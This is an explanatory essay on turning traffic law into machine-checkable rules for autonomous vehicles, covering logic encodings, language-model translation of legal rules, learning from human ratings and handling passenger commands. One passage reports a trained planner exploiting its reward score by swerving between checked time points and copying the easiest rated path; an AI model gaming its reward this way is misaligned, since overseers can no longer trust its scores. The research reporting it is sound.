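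The distance rule has two versions, one that tests for clear compliance and one that tests for a clear violation. Both exempt vehicles driving in a convoy. The violation version also exempts vehicles at 10 metres per second or less, because traffic that is just moving off may lawfully bunch up. A vehicle outside a convoy that follows too closely at 5 metres per second therefore meets neither test, so the program leaves the case undecided and a lawyer has to look at it.

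Westhofen and colleagues formalised 111 rules this way, 62 per cent of them completely. The rest depended on terms they could define only in part or not at all. Fewer than 60 of the more than 600 terms had this problem, and about half of those were vague legal concepts. The lawyers could not list every exception to "generally", because German law leaves such exceptions to be decided case by case.

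For this reason a correct formula cannot guarantee that a vehicle complies with German law. A vehicle may satisfy the formula in a situation that its programmers never considered, and a court may still find that it followed too closely. Westhofen and colleagues concluded that the program's verdicts cannot perfectly match a lawyer's. They aim instead for a lawyer to agree as often as possible when the program finds that a vehicle complied.

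Any specification also contains assumptions that are easy to overlook. *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone crossing the road beside a marked pedestrian crossing instead of on it. Developers might reasonably assume that an adult will wait for the vehicle to pass, but a child may believe they have priority beside the crossing too. Salem and colleagues want developers to record such assumptions with the legal source of each requirement, so that others can look for situations where the assumptions fail.

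### Where translation gets stuck

*Undefined terms* are the most obvious obstacle. On German motorways, a vehicle may pass slow or queuing traffic on the right, but only at a slightly higher speed. Maierhofer and colleagues had to put a number on "slightly" and chose 5.55 metres per second, or 20 km/h. They also had to define congestion, which in their monitor begins when at least three vehicles ahead in the lane are travelling at 10 km/h or less. Even ordinary nouns need defining. Westhofen and colleagues warn that engineers and lawyers may disagree about what counts as a vehicle, which was also Hart's example, and that an autonomous vehicle might then behave wrongly near a tram or train.

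Exceptions can outnumber the rules they qualify. Queensland's rule 141 forbids drivers to overtake on the left, but permits it for cyclists, for motorcyclists filtering through traffic, on multi-lane roads, past stationary vehicles and past vehicles turning right, each under its own conditions. A programmer can at least find these exceptions in the text of the rule, whereas others exist only in court decisions.

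*Conflicts between rules* may go unnoticed until somebody tries to program the rules. In Nevada, drivers outside business and residential districts must signal for at least 300 feet before they turn. Drivers also may not travel more than 200 feet in a centre turn lane before turning left. A human driver starts signalling before entering the lane, leaves the indicator on and never notices a problem. But if the programmer treats entering the lane and making the turn as separate manoeuvres, each with its own signal, the vehicle cannot obey both rules.

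*Appeals to the driver's judgment* go further than undefined terms because they leave the decision itself to the driver. Rule 171 of the British Highway Code requires drivers to stop behind the line at a stop sign, which is easy to check, and then to wait for "a safe gap in the traffic". Whether a gap is safe depends on the speed of the approaching traffic, the view, the road surface and how quickly the vehicle accelerates. It also depends on how much risk is acceptable, which the rule was supposed to specify.

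### Rules that give way to stronger rules

Logicians have a good method for exceptions and conflicts. A defeasible rule holds unless a stronger rule applies. Hanif Bhuiyan and colleagues, in another paper in Borges and colleagues' collection, used such rules to encode Queensland's overtaking law. In simplified form, two of the rules are:

- r1: ⇒ [F] overtake_on_left
- r2: vehicle_ahead_stationary, safe_to_pass_on_left ⇒ [P] overtake_on_left
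- r2 > r1

Here [F] means "forbidden", [P] means "permitted", and the last line gives r2 priority over r1. If the vehicle ahead is moving, only r1 applies and overtaking on the left is forbidden. If the vehicle ahead is stationary and there is room to pass safely, both rules apply, but r2 overrides r1, so overtaking on the left is permitted. When lawmakers or courts add an exception, the programmer adds one rule and its priority. With a formula like the one for following distance, the programmer would have to rewrite the conditions each time.

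This method does not catch mistakes in translating the law into logic. The Queensland rule lets drivers pass a stationary vehicle on the left if they can do so safely. The encoding published by Bhuiyan and colleagues allows this only if they can do so in a marked lane. On a road without marked lanes, a driver could therefore pass a stationary vehicle legally but break the encoded rule.

The logic also leaves "safe" undefined, so another part of the system still has to decide whether "safe_to_pass_on_left" is true.

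Henry Prakken, who studies law and artificial intelligence, argued in 2017 that autonomous systems should be "rule-guided" and not "rule-governed". He treats the law as one factor alongside social conventions, individual or social goals and common sense, which sometimes override it. Designers would still have to represent what the law requires, but the specification would also have to cover these other factors.

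*Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) separates the rule from the excuse in a different way. It encodes the Highway Code's junction rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program can convert into Prolog, a programming language built from if-then rules. People and vehicles can then use the same text. When a simulated vehicle reaches a stop sign, it queries the Prolog program to check whether it may enter the junction, and the program can list the steps that led to its answer.

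In the simulation, programs called monitors record every potential violation. Other programs, called validators, then determine whether it is punishable or falls under an exception. If an ambulance runs a red light, for example, a monitor would record it and a validator could excuse it. This is close to how courts treat human drivers, but it settles only whether to punish a violation afterwards, while the vehicle must decide before acting whether an exception applies.

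Sartor and colleagues also found that the Highway Code contains two kinds of rule. Those with MUST or MUST NOT in capitals restate legal duties, so breaking them is an offence. Most of the others describe how a good driver behaves, using phrases such as "should" and "take extra care". These are closer to reasonable care and harder to encode. The researchers expect to need extra rules to supply the common sense that the Code relies on. Their simulation had only three roads and two junctions, and assumed the vehicles' sensors were always right.

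### Thresholds from recorded driving

When a rule uses a word such as "abrupt" or "sufficient", programmers can look for a threshold in recorded traffic. They measure the relevant quantity each time the rule applies and see how the values vary across drivers. Then they choose a threshold and check how many more drivers would break the rule if the threshold were moved slightly. If a small change would put another fifth of all drivers in breach, the data alone cannot justify the choice.

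Maierhofer and colleagues chose their thresholds themselves, but their results show where this kind of calibration would make sense. They set the limit for abrupt braking at 2 m/s², and about 95 per cent of the recorded drivers obeyed the resulting rule against unnecessary braking. Although the recordings were short and many drivers had no reason to brake, the threshold does not seem far from ordinary driving. Ordinary driving is relevant evidence for the meaning of a word like "abrupt", because the word refers to what other drivers expect.

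Following distance is different because more than a third of the drivers failed that test. A threshold fitted to their habits would have the same fault as RSS values fitted to typical driving. The StVO requires drivers to leave enough room to stop in time, regardless of what most drivers do.

Programmers can also test a threshold by asking people. Bhuiyan and colleagues showed ordinary drivers and experts 40 overtaking manoeuvres and compared their verdicts with those of a program based on the encoded rules. Some manoeuvres were clearly legal or illegal, while others were close to the program's thresholds for terms such as "safe distance". On average, 84 per cent of participants agreed with the program in the clear cases and 59 per cent in the borderline ones, which is not much better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two verdicts. Bhuiyan and colleagues take the lower agreement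 as confirmation that those cases were borderline. The result also means that a vehicle driving close to the threshold will do things that many people consider illegal.

### May the vehicle cross a solid line?

The double-parked van raises all these difficulties. Suppose the van is in Germany, on a road where a solid white line separates the two directions of traffic. The StVO forbids crossing the line, requires drivers to keep to the right of it, and lists no exception for obstacles.

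The courts have made one. For *Making the Implicit Explicit*, another paper in Borges and colleagues' collection, legal experts examined 173 German court decisions about the solid line and found 35 that stated a rule of their own. Under one of these rules, a driver may cross the line to pass a parked vehicle, or one that is stopping for more than a short time, if this does not endanger other traffic. As defeasible rules, this becomes:

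- r1: solid_line ⇒ [F] cross
- r2: solid_line, vehicle_stopped_ahead, not_just_briefly, no_danger ⇒ [P] cross
- r2 > r1

So the vehicle may cross if it can establish two things. The first is how long the van will stay. In 1960 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm held that an obstacle present "only for a short moment" does not justify crossing. If the van's driver will be back in a minute, the autonomous vehicle should probably wait. It can look for clues, such as someone at the wheel or a person unloading boxes, but the court did not say how many minutes make a short moment. Another rule from the German decisions forbids crossing to pass a vehicle waiting to turn left, presumably because the waiting vehicle will soon move.

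The second condition is that crossing endangers nobody. The Hamm court required that "a hazard to other traffic is ruled out". Taken literally, this requirement can never be met beside a school, because a child might be standing behind the van. A judge would read the phrase sensibly and ask whether there was any real sign of danger. The programmer has to replace the phrase with a maximum risk, and so must again decide how much risk a manoeuvre may impose.

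Even if both conditions hold, r2 only permits the vehicle to cross. The vehicle would also comply with both rules if it kept waiting. Whether it crosses then depends on how much weight its objective gives to progress.

### Breaking the law only to avoid a collision

Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering at Stanford, has worked on this question with Ford. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he argues that an autonomous vehicle should break traffic law only when necessary to avoid a collision. For example, if a bicycle gets in its way and there is no oncoming traffic, it may cross a double yellow line to avoid hitting the rider. Gerdes thinks this would violate the traffic code but not the law as a whole, because appeal decisions and jury instructions treat the duty of care to other road users as fundamental.

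The exception is narrow. The vehicle may not swerve into an oncoming car to spare the cyclist, because the people in that car have done nothing wrong. It also may not speed just because other drivers do, a practice some developers defend as naturalistic driving. Gerdes's main reason for these limits is that obeying traffic law lets people hold these machines to account, and a developer that picks which laws to follow weakens that control.

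Now suppose the van is parked on a quiet, straight street with a solid line, a clear view and no other traffic. The autonomous vehicle is stopped behind it, so there is no collision to avoid. Under Gerdes's test, the vehicle could not break the law to get past, so it would have to wait until someone moved the van. Most human drivers would go round it. Several of the 18 experts whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed would have let a vehicle cross a double yellow line to overtake a slow cyclist, even though nothing was blocking the road.

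Gerdes could reply that passing the van is legal where the law contains an exception for obstructions. This is true in Germany, and in places whose traffic codes let drivers cross the centre line to get round an obstruction. But the vehicle can use the exception only if the developer has found and encoded it, and the German one was in court decisions, not in the regulations. Where neither lawmakers nor courts have recognised an exception, the vehicle stays where it is. Calling a remote operator doesn't help much, because the operator would have to order the same violation.

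The Hamm court's test is more generous, accepting any "compelling reason" as long as the manoeuvre creates no danger. It would let the blocked vehicle proceed, but a company could interpret it too broadly. Saving a passenger five minutes is not very compelling on one trip, but over a million trips the company would have a strong commercial interest in treating it as compelling. A middle course would be to add blocked lanes to Gerdes's exception, require a minimum wait and a clear view, and have someone review every use. The vehicle's log would make this far easier than reviewing what human drivers do. Lawmakers would be better placed than developers to write the exception.

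### Language models as translators

Translating traffic rules into logic by hand is slow, and the work has to be redone whenever the law changes. In 2026, two groups reported on using language models for the translation.

Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, tested a model on 20 rules that German courts had derived from the solid line, translated into English. A single prompt took the model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, through four stages:

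1. Identify who is acting, what they are doing, under what conditions, and whether the rule forbids, permits or requires it.
2. Describe the scene, including what the rule takes for granted, such as the lane for oncoming traffic on the other side of the line.
3. Write the rule in Prolog, using a list of 60 ready-made predicates where possible.
4. Set out the result in a fixed format with a short explanation, so that a person can check it.

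Human assessors judged 15 of the 20 translations correct. Without the four stages, but with 19 worked examples to imitate, the same model translated 12 correctly from ordinary English and 11 from a simplified, more logical English. A difference of three or four rules is small. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, so the scores probably understate what current systems can do.

None of the methods could translate a rule that forbids drivers to start overtaking where the lane is so narrow that they would have to cross the line, because the programs they produced left out the link between the narrow lane and the ban. The four-stage prompt also mistranslated a rule on crossing a line at the left edge of the road to park on the verge, which both simpler methods got right. Prolog has no built-in operators for time, so "stop until the light turns green" tended to become a permanent ban. When two translated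 rules conflicted, the model's output did not consistently specify which had priority.

Even translations that passed kept some of the vagueness. The assessors accepted the four-stage version of a rule that a driver may cross the line "only in exceptional cases", though no sensor can detect an exceptional case. Zin and colleagues acknowledge that the model tended to turn a phrase like "safe distance" into the predicate "safe_distance" without specifying a distance. Such a predicate is faithful to the law, but a vehicle cannot use it until someone supplies a number.

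Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, worked on the earlier step of finding which laws apply. They split four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard into 310 provisions, and defined 227 tags for features of a traffic scene, such as "T-intersection". They then trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to decide which tags each provision mentions. Their system looks up every provision whose tags are all present in a given scene, and the language model sorts the contents into what the vehicle must do and what it must not do.

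On average, the model found 95 per cent of the correct tags, but about 24 per cent of the tags it assigned were wrong. A missing tag makes a provision apply too widely. An extra tag may prevent the system from finding the provision when it does apply, and nothing would alert the vehicle that a law was missing.

To test the whole process, the researchers reduced 5,897 recorded Chinese traffic scenarios to 896 distinct combinations of tags and worked out the correct requirements by hand. The system scored 0.73 out of 1 for required behaviour and 0.77 for forbidden behaviour. The best alternatives, which also looked up legal texts, scored 0.36 and 0.39. The improvement is large, but the scores measure how many words the system's answer shares with the correct one. "Stop before the stop line" and "stop after the stop line" share four of their five words and would score 0.8. The scores therefore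 do not show how often a vehicle following the system's answers would obey the law.

Jian and colleagues also used their system to monitor a competition between 20 autonomous vehicles on real roads, with simulated traffic added. The organisers had designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations. More than half of the vehicles failed to give way properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians at marked crossings, and 85 per cent broke the rules on lane markings, for instance by crossing double solid yellow lines or changing lanes across a solid white one. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings.

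Jian and colleagues add that future vehicles will need more flexible ways to apply such rules, because temporarily breaking one may be justified when safety is at stake. A monitor that cannot account for justifications would record the same violation for a vehicle that drifts across a solid line and one that stops behind a parked van, checks the road and crosses the line to pass it.

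## Can reasonable driving be learned from what people do and approve?

A programmer who encodes traffic law has to choose a number for each vague term, such as "safe" or "sufficient". Developers can avoid making many of these choices explicitly by training a neural network on human driving or human judgments. The network can imitate recorded drives, infer what the drivers were trying to achieve, or learn from people's ratings of alternative paths.

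### Imitation, inferred rewards and preferences

In imitation learning, the network receives camera images from a recorded drive and predicts the vehicle's path over the next few seconds. Training reduces the distance between the predicted path and the one the driver took. The network can pick up timing and courtesy that nobody has managed to define. But demonstrations "record what happened, not what should have happened", as Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. A recording doesn't show why the driver chose that path, or which others would have been just as good.

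Developers use inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer a driver's objective from recorded driving. They list features φ₁, φ₂ and so on, such as delay and clearance, and assume that the driver was maximising a weighted sum of them, Σ *w*ⱼφⱼ. The program then searches for weights that make the recorded driving score better than the alternatives. For example, a driver behind a cyclist may have to either wait ten seconds or overtake with half a metre too little room. Waiting implies that the driver counts each missing metre as at least 20 seconds of delay, and overtaking implies at most 20. Many such choices narrow the range of possible weights.

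The inference fails if drivers do not choose consistently. *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (2019) points out that people systematically depart from maximising expected utility, particularly when they interact with other drivers, and that a vehicle that mispredicts them may crash. The method also cannot give weight to a feature the developer left out.

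In preference training, people compare or score several paths through the same scene. They can judge manoeuvres too dangerous to try on a real road and reject things that drivers commonly do. However, *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) notes that people find it hard to judge speed and comfort from a simulation. Ratings also leave out the raters' reasons unless someone asks for them.

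Developers now often combine these methods. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, expects training to begin with large collections of video, continue with imitation and finish with feedback on safety and preferences. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) describes a planner that starts with imitation and then learns from moments when a human took over. The same paper describes DriveDPO, a method that learns from "preferences" no person expressed. It chooses the better and worse path in each pair using their similarity to human driving and a simulated safety score.

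### The Reasonable Crowd

If people disagreed about most manoeuvres, their preferences would be a poor guide to reasonable driving. Helou and colleagues, most of them at the autonomous vehicle company Motional, tested for such disagreement using 92 simulated traffic scenes and 576 ways of driving through them. The scenes were sunny and had no bicycles, traffic lights or stop signs. Other road users followed fixed paths.

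Sixty-five people recruited online watched pairs of videos and chose the one in which they thought the driving was more reasonable. Each had reported more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America and had passed a test on easy pairs. They made 40,560 judgments about 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

Helou and colleagues measure agreement as

*a* = |*n*₁ − *n*₂| / (*n*₁ + *n*₂),

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people who preferred each video. An even split gives 0 and a unanimous choice gives 1. The table converts *a* into the size of the majority and shows how often two models picked the video that the crowd ranked higher.

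| Size of majority | Pairs | Rulebook correct | Random forest correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 57% | 61% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 66% | 65% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 72% | 76% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 75% | 83% |
| 90–100% | 763 | 87% | 93% |

More than nine in ten people agreed on 45 per cent of the pairs, and opinion was split almost evenly on about 11 per cent.

Experts wrote 14 driving rules and ranked them in a rulebook before seeing any of these judgments. A small decision tree fitted to the data decided the pairs that the rulebook left unranked. The random forest, a large set of decision trees, used the same 14 rules but learned from the crowd how to combine them. Overall, the rulebook was right on 78 per cent of pairs, a fitted weighted sum on 79 per cent and the random forest on 82 per cent. The median annotator agreed with the crowd's ranking on 84 per cent, so a better model could gain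 little.

Some disagreements between the crowd and the experts exposed faults in the rules:

- The rulebook favoured changing lanes to give more room to a pedestrian who was not on the road. All 14 annotators thought it more reasonable to stay in the lane.
- Of 34 annotators, 33 preferred passing a pedestrian on the road slowly to passing much faster, although the slower path broke the clearance rule by more.
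- All 14 annotators preferred going slightly onto the wrong side of the road to squeezing past a vehicle on the right. The rulebook ranked them the other way round, because keeping to the correct side had priority however small the violation.

The models learned from the crowd's data also made a serious error. In one pair of videos, the vehicle hit a pedestrian in one and a second vehicle in the other. Of 34 annotators, 29 judged hitting the vehicle more reasonable, but both the weighted sum and the random forest rated hitting the pedestrian as more reasonable. The rulebook could not make this mistake because its top rule was to avoid hitting pedestrians. A model can therefore match the crowd four times out of five and still be wrong about the most important case. The videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had happened, which may explain some of the five dissenting votes.

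### Waymo's raters

Later work has moved from simulated scenes to recorded streets. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, published 4,021 short recordings of rare situations from Waymo's vehicles, such as a scooter falling over or a flock of birds on the road. They released human ratings for 479 of the recordings. The rating process had four steps:

1. A labeller marked the earliest moment when the critical event was visible.
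2. A prediction model generated up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and a program and sampling reduced them to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12.
3. A trained rater picked three paths, at least one of which had to be appropriate.
4. Each path started with 10 points. The rater took off 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. Raters could take off more when several faults occurred together.

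The raters were therefore applying someone else's weighted sum. Read literally, the scale gives 8 points both to a path whose only fault is a near miss and to one that brakes needlessly and then hesitates. The raters could also look ahead in the recording to see how each path would fit with what other road users did next. This helped them spot collisions, but reasonable care depends on what a driver could know at the time. If a path passes a double-parked van too fast and no child happens to step out, the recording shows no harm.

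To score a new path, Xu and colleagues compare it with the three rated ones three and five seconds ahead. For each comparison they calculate

score = *s* × 0.1^max(*d* − 1, 0).

Here *s* is the human rating. The error *d* is the larger of the lengthwise and sideways distances between the two paths, each divided by its tolerance. The final score is the average of the best of the three results at each of the two times, with a minimum of 4. A path within the tolerances gets the full rating, and one that exceeds a tolerance by 20 per cent gets 63 per cent of it.

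At about 25 mph and above, the sideways tolerance is 1 metre after three seconds and 1.8 metres after five. If the top-rated path leaves a cyclist 1.5 metres of room, a path that leaves 0.6 metres can earn the same score. The minimum score is 4, so a sensible path unlike anything the raters saw scores the same as a disastrous one.

Even so, the score measures something that distance from the recorded drive does not. Among 19 entries to a Waymo competition, the two measures were only mildly correlated. One entry's average distance from the recorded paths was among the smallest, but it scored well below most of its rivals by the raters' standard.

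### Training planners on the ratings

After training a planner by imitation, many research teams now use the rater score as a reward to train it further. Lu and colleagues, at the carmaker Li Auto and Tsinghua University, gave four imitation-trained planners 128 attempts at each scene and counted only the best one. All four still scored below the recorded drives, which averaged 8.13 out of 10. Imitation had left each planner proposing small variations on one manoeuvre, so extra attempts hardly helped.

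The researchers then trained a planner to produce paths for eight named intentions, including accelerating, braking and changing lanes. The best of 128 attempts now scored 9.14. But a vehicle on the road has no raters to pick its best attempt, so a second stage of training adjusted which paths the planner favoured. The planner produced 16 paths per scene, two for each intention, and the training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. On 100 scenes held out from this stage, the planner's score rose from 7.7 to 8.2.

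Lu and colleagues changed the reward used in training because the planner could exploit the original. The standard score checks a path only at three and five seconds, so the planner could swerve in between. It also counts only the best match with a rated path, so the planner could learn to copy whichever highly rated path was easiest. Their version checks every second and combines all the raters' paths, giving more weight to those with higher ratings.

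Few ratings are available. *DriveMA* (2026) trains on the same 479 rated examples, and *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) trains on 120 of them and reports a score of 8.30 on most of the rest. A planner can fit the ratings in these scenes without learning anything that applies to other scenes. When Lu and colleagues retrained a rival planner, Curious-VLA, on 338 rated scenes, its average score rose by 1.33 points over all 438 scenes but by only 0.15 on the 100 held-out scenes.

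### Learned shares of responsibility

A recording of two vehicles avoiding each other contains information about which one made way. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses traffic data to estimate each driver's duties, which RSS fixes in advance.

They define a safety margin *h*. It is the smallest distance that two vehicles would reach within the next second if both kept their speed and direction, minus 0.4 metres. The margin may shrink, but only gradually:

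d*h*/d*t* + 0.5*h* ≥ 0.

A margin of 4 metres may therefore shrink by at most 2 metres per second. The researchers split the left-hand side into one contribution from each driver, *c*₁ and *c*₂. A driver's contribution contains the whole effect of that driver's own braking, accelerating and steering, and half of everything else. Each driver must then satisfy

*c*ᵢ ≥ γᵢ,

where γᵢ is that driver's share of responsibility. A share of 0 means an equal split, a positive share means doing more than half, and a negative share means doing less. If γ₁ + γ₂ is at least 0 and both drivers do their part, adding the two conditions gives the original one, so the vehicles stay safe.

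A neural network estimates γ from an image of the road layout and the vehicles' positions and speeds. The network is trained, roughly, to find the largest shares of responsibility that the recorded drivers still met. If following drivers consistently brake to keep their distance, the network can assign them a large share. In data from Boston, it assigned more responsibility to a following driver than to the driver in front. It also assigned a large share to a driver stopped at a junction while someone else crossed.

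Cosner and colleagues also applied the shares to a crash between a car turning onto a road and one already on it. At first the joining driver had the larger share, but the shares evened out as the car entered the lane. The researchers concluded that the other driver, who kept accelerating, was ultimately to blame, though the joining driver had merged irresponsibly. They acknowledge that the analysis is subjective. A court might give more weight to who had priority.

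The researchers tested the shares in driving by making a simulated vehicle accelerate more than it should and using the safety condition to correct it. They compared the learned shares with an equal split and with a version that assumed the worst about everyone else. Over 120 ten-second scenes, the learned and worst-case versions each had a safety violation rate of 0.8 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for the equal split. The learned version also travelled 6 per cent further than the worst-case one. These rates probably correspond to one and three scenes, too few to show that learned shares are safer than equal ones.

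Duties are also hard to separate from wishes. A driver who leaves a large gap may be giving way or just in no hurry, and the recording looks the same. The researchers deal with this by assuming the largest shares that fit the data, but even a correct estimate would describe local custom. If drivers in some city seldom let anyone merge, the network will learn that they have little responsibility to do so.

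### When common driving is careless

Systems trained by imitation or with inferred rewards learn drivers' bad habits along with the good ones. Many drivers in the German motorway recordings that Maierhofer and colleagues analysed were speeding or following too closely. The legal scholar Peter Westen, quoted in Tobia's *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (2018), makes the general objection that "average is not the same as right or appropriate."

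Some developers still want their vehicles to match the flow of traffic. Suppose most people drive at 65 mph on a road with a 55 mph limit. Many drivers will overtake a vehicle doing 55, some impatiently, and every overtaking carries some risk. Other people may also find it easier to predict a vehicle that drives as they do, and under the draft British safety principles, vehicles should behave in ways that other road users understand. The argument is convincing for matters of coordination, such as how long to pause at a four-way stop, because the considerate thing to do in those cases depends largely on what others expect.

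The case for exceeding the limit to match other traffic is much weaker in towns, where the extra danger falls partly on people outside that traffic. A vehicle doing 36 mph in a 30 mph zone has 44 per cent more kinetic energy than one at the limit, and a pedestrian it might hit has not agreed to the local habit. Chris Gerdes's objection to developers choosing which laws to follow also applies. Thousands of identical vehicles that speed because others do will also raise the usual speed, and developers may then train the next version on recordings of that faster traffic.

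A vehicle can often reduce the friction lawfully, for instance by keeping out of the overtaking lane. Typical driving is therefore a reasonable guide to timing and etiquette within the law, but a poor reason to break it.

In the draft British principles, the Department for Transport wants any safety assessment that uses comparisons with human drivers, or data derived from them, to use data that represents similar places and circumstances. The drivers should also be "sufficiently representative of GB drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". This wording concerns how officials assess a vehicle, so it does not clearly apply to the data a developer uses for training.

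The filter would remove many drivers, since most of those in the German recordings broke at least one of the rules tested. Drone footage, such as that used for the proposed driver foundation model, cannot show whether a driver was looking at a phone. The filter would also accept a sober, attentive driver who passes a school at the speed limit while children are arriving, even if a careful driver would have slowed down.

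### What people mean by "reasonable"

People's ratings might avoid this problem if raters judged what drivers should do instead of what they usually do. Experiments suggest that people consider both when they judge what is reasonable. Kevin Tobia, a legal scholar, asked 48 people for the reasonable amount of 20 things, such as the number of calories a person eats in a day. He compared their answers with estimates of the average and ideal amounts that other people had given in an earlier study. For 17 of the 20 items, the mean "reasonable" answer lay between the average and the ideal.

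In a second experiment, 59 people answered as if they were jurors. The average and the ideal together again predicted their answers better than either did alone. A third experiment used quantities from legal disputes, such as the delay before a criminal trial starts. Participants estimated the average delay at 17 weeks, thought 7 weeks would be ideal, and considered 10 weeks reasonable.

Other studies have reached similar conclusions. *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (Jaeger, 2021) found that community custom influenced lay judgments more than whether precautions were cost-justified, as in the Hand formula. *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* (Tobia, 2026) reviews the later evidence and concludes that it counts against both intuitive cost-benefit analysis and a demanding moral test. The evidence instead supports a standard between what people do and what they ought to do,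 according to the review.

If judgments about driving follow the same pattern, relying on what people call reasonable will only partly correct common habits. Suppose people believe drivers average 36 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit, and think 28 would be ideal. They might call 32 reasonable, which is better than the average but still illegal. Their answer would also depend on their beliefs about how other people drive, and those beliefs may be wrong.

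The choice of raters also matters. In workshops for the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), many drivers considered most people careful and competent, while many non-drivers disagreed and said they felt unsafe on the roads. The Reasonable Crowd accepted only experienced drivers as raters, so it left out many of the people a vehicle might hit. When workshop participants discussed a road incident, they also tended to assume that a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. People may therefore judge the same path more harshly after a crash than before anything has gone wrong.

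A large majority is still useful evidence. When nine in ten people prefer one path, a planner that would choose the other probably has a fault, and the developer should look for it. Jurors are lay people too, so the majority gives some indication of what a jury might think. But a choice between two videos shows only which one raters think is better, and the driving in both may be careless. Raters who watch a car pass a van once also cannot tell whether the risk to a hidden child is one in 10,000 or one in ten million, so the developer has to estimate that risk by other means.

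## Can the vehicle act on what its passenger means?

A planner trained on recordings and ratings can learn how people generally like a vehicle to drive, but not what one passenger wants on a given trip. The passenger has to tell it, and people tend to give drivers short, incomplete instructions. A taxi driver fills the gaps from experience, asks when in doubt and refuses some requests. An autonomous vehicle that takes spoken commands has to do the same.

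### Commands that need interpretation

"Stop over there" does not identify a place. *Vision and Language* (Greer, Keskar et al., 2026) gives a similar example, "stop here by the person", which could describe several sensible actions. If the possible places are a few metres apart, the vehicle should choose the safest legal one and announce it, so that the passenger can object. If they are on opposite sides of a busy road, it should ask which one the passenger means. It should ask early, because at 30 mph it covers about 54 metres during a four-second exchange and may pass the place before the passenger answers.

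A passenger who says "as fast as you can" leaves out a limit that most people would take for granted. The vehicle should comply in part, driving briskly within the law and its usual safety margins. It need not ask whether the passenger meant the speed limit to apply, because the answer would not change what it may do. It could reasonably ask whether the passenger would accept a less comfortable ride, because passengers can give up their own comfort.

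A passenger who says "Go through the red light" is asking the vehicle to break the law, so it should refuse, though it can still look for a quicker route. When a request is dangerous only here and now, the vehicle should do as much of it as is safe. A passenger who asks to get out on a motorway wants the trip to end, so the vehicle can take the next exit and stop there. Requests for more caution need less scrutiny than requests for less. If a passenger shouts that there is a child behind the van, the vehicle should slow down, because a false alarm would delay the trip by only a few seconds and ignoring a correct warning could kill the child.

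The right response also depends on who is speaking, which might be the person who booked the trip, a child in the back seat or a stranger shouting through the window. Anyone on board should be able to ask the vehicle to pull over. If someone asks for a new destination, the vehicle should confirm it with whoever booked the trip. It should refuse a stranger who orders it to unlock the doors.

### From speech to motion

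A language model can turn a request into a high-level decision, such as "stop" or "change lanes", and leave the movement to a separate planner. Or the request can go straight into the neural network that produces the path. Greer and colleagues see a risk in each design. A high-level decision often leaves the exact motion unspecified, so safety depends mainly on the planner. When the request influences the path directly, a misunderstanding can immediately affect the vehicle's movement.

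Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, built a simple version of the first design:

1. Speech recognition software transcribes the request.
2. A language model reduces it to "drive faster", "drive more carefully" or "stop".
3. The model asks the passenger, "You want me to [action], is this correct?"
4. Once the passenger agrees, the vehicle switches to the matching driving style.
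5. If safety then prevents the vehicle from doing what the passenger wanted, another language model explains why, for example by mentioning a traffic light ahead.

The model classified 32 of 33 test requests correctly. It misclassified the other, a request to stop, as a request for careful driving. The confirmation question lets a passenger correct such a mistake, but it also delays an emergency stop, so the vehicle would do better to start slowing down before the passenger answers.

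Braoui and colleagues trained the fast and careful styles with different rewards. The fast style earns twice as much for driving close to the speed limit, and the careful style loses points for jerky movement. Both lose many points for speeding or crashing. Neither style caused a collision in 25 simulated city trips each. The fast style averaged 4.51 metres per second and the careful one 4.40, a difference that would save about 30 seconds on a 20-minute trip. The fast style followed the vehicle ahead by an average of 3.0 seconds, and the careful style by 6.4.

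A passenger choosing among three styles cannot ask the vehicle to stop behind the grey car just past the junction. Vision-language-action models can at least accept such a request, because they take in words along with camera images. Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer (2026), in *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning*, added passengers' instructions to the prompt of OpenEMMA, an open-source planner of this kind. The prompt also told the model to put the instruction first unless it was unsafe, in which case it should choose the safest alternative, and left the model to judge what was unsafe.

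The researchers compared the planned paths with those of human drivers in 849 recorded scenes. Without instructions, the planner sometimes produced paths that went far outside the scene, and instructions prevented most of these failures. When the researchers left out the worst 2.5 per cent of scenes, the benefit largely disappeared. The average error was 2.88 metres without an instruction and 2.93 with one. It fell to 2.73 only when they chose the best wording for each scene after seeing the results. Instructions of up to four words, which a hurried passenger might well use, increased the error from 3.00 to 3.32 metres.

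These results are weak, especially since people wrote the instructions to fit the recorded manoeuvres. But the researchers used a small open model, and a stronger one might make better use of the instructions.

### Testing whether the words matter

A vehicle that turns left after the passenger says "turn left" might have turned left anyway. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark, tests whether the instruction affects what the vehicle does. It runs each scene twice, starting with the same road, traffic and sensor history and changing only the instruction. The two instructions, such as "turn left" and "go straight on", are both feasible, but the vehicle cannot follow both in one run.

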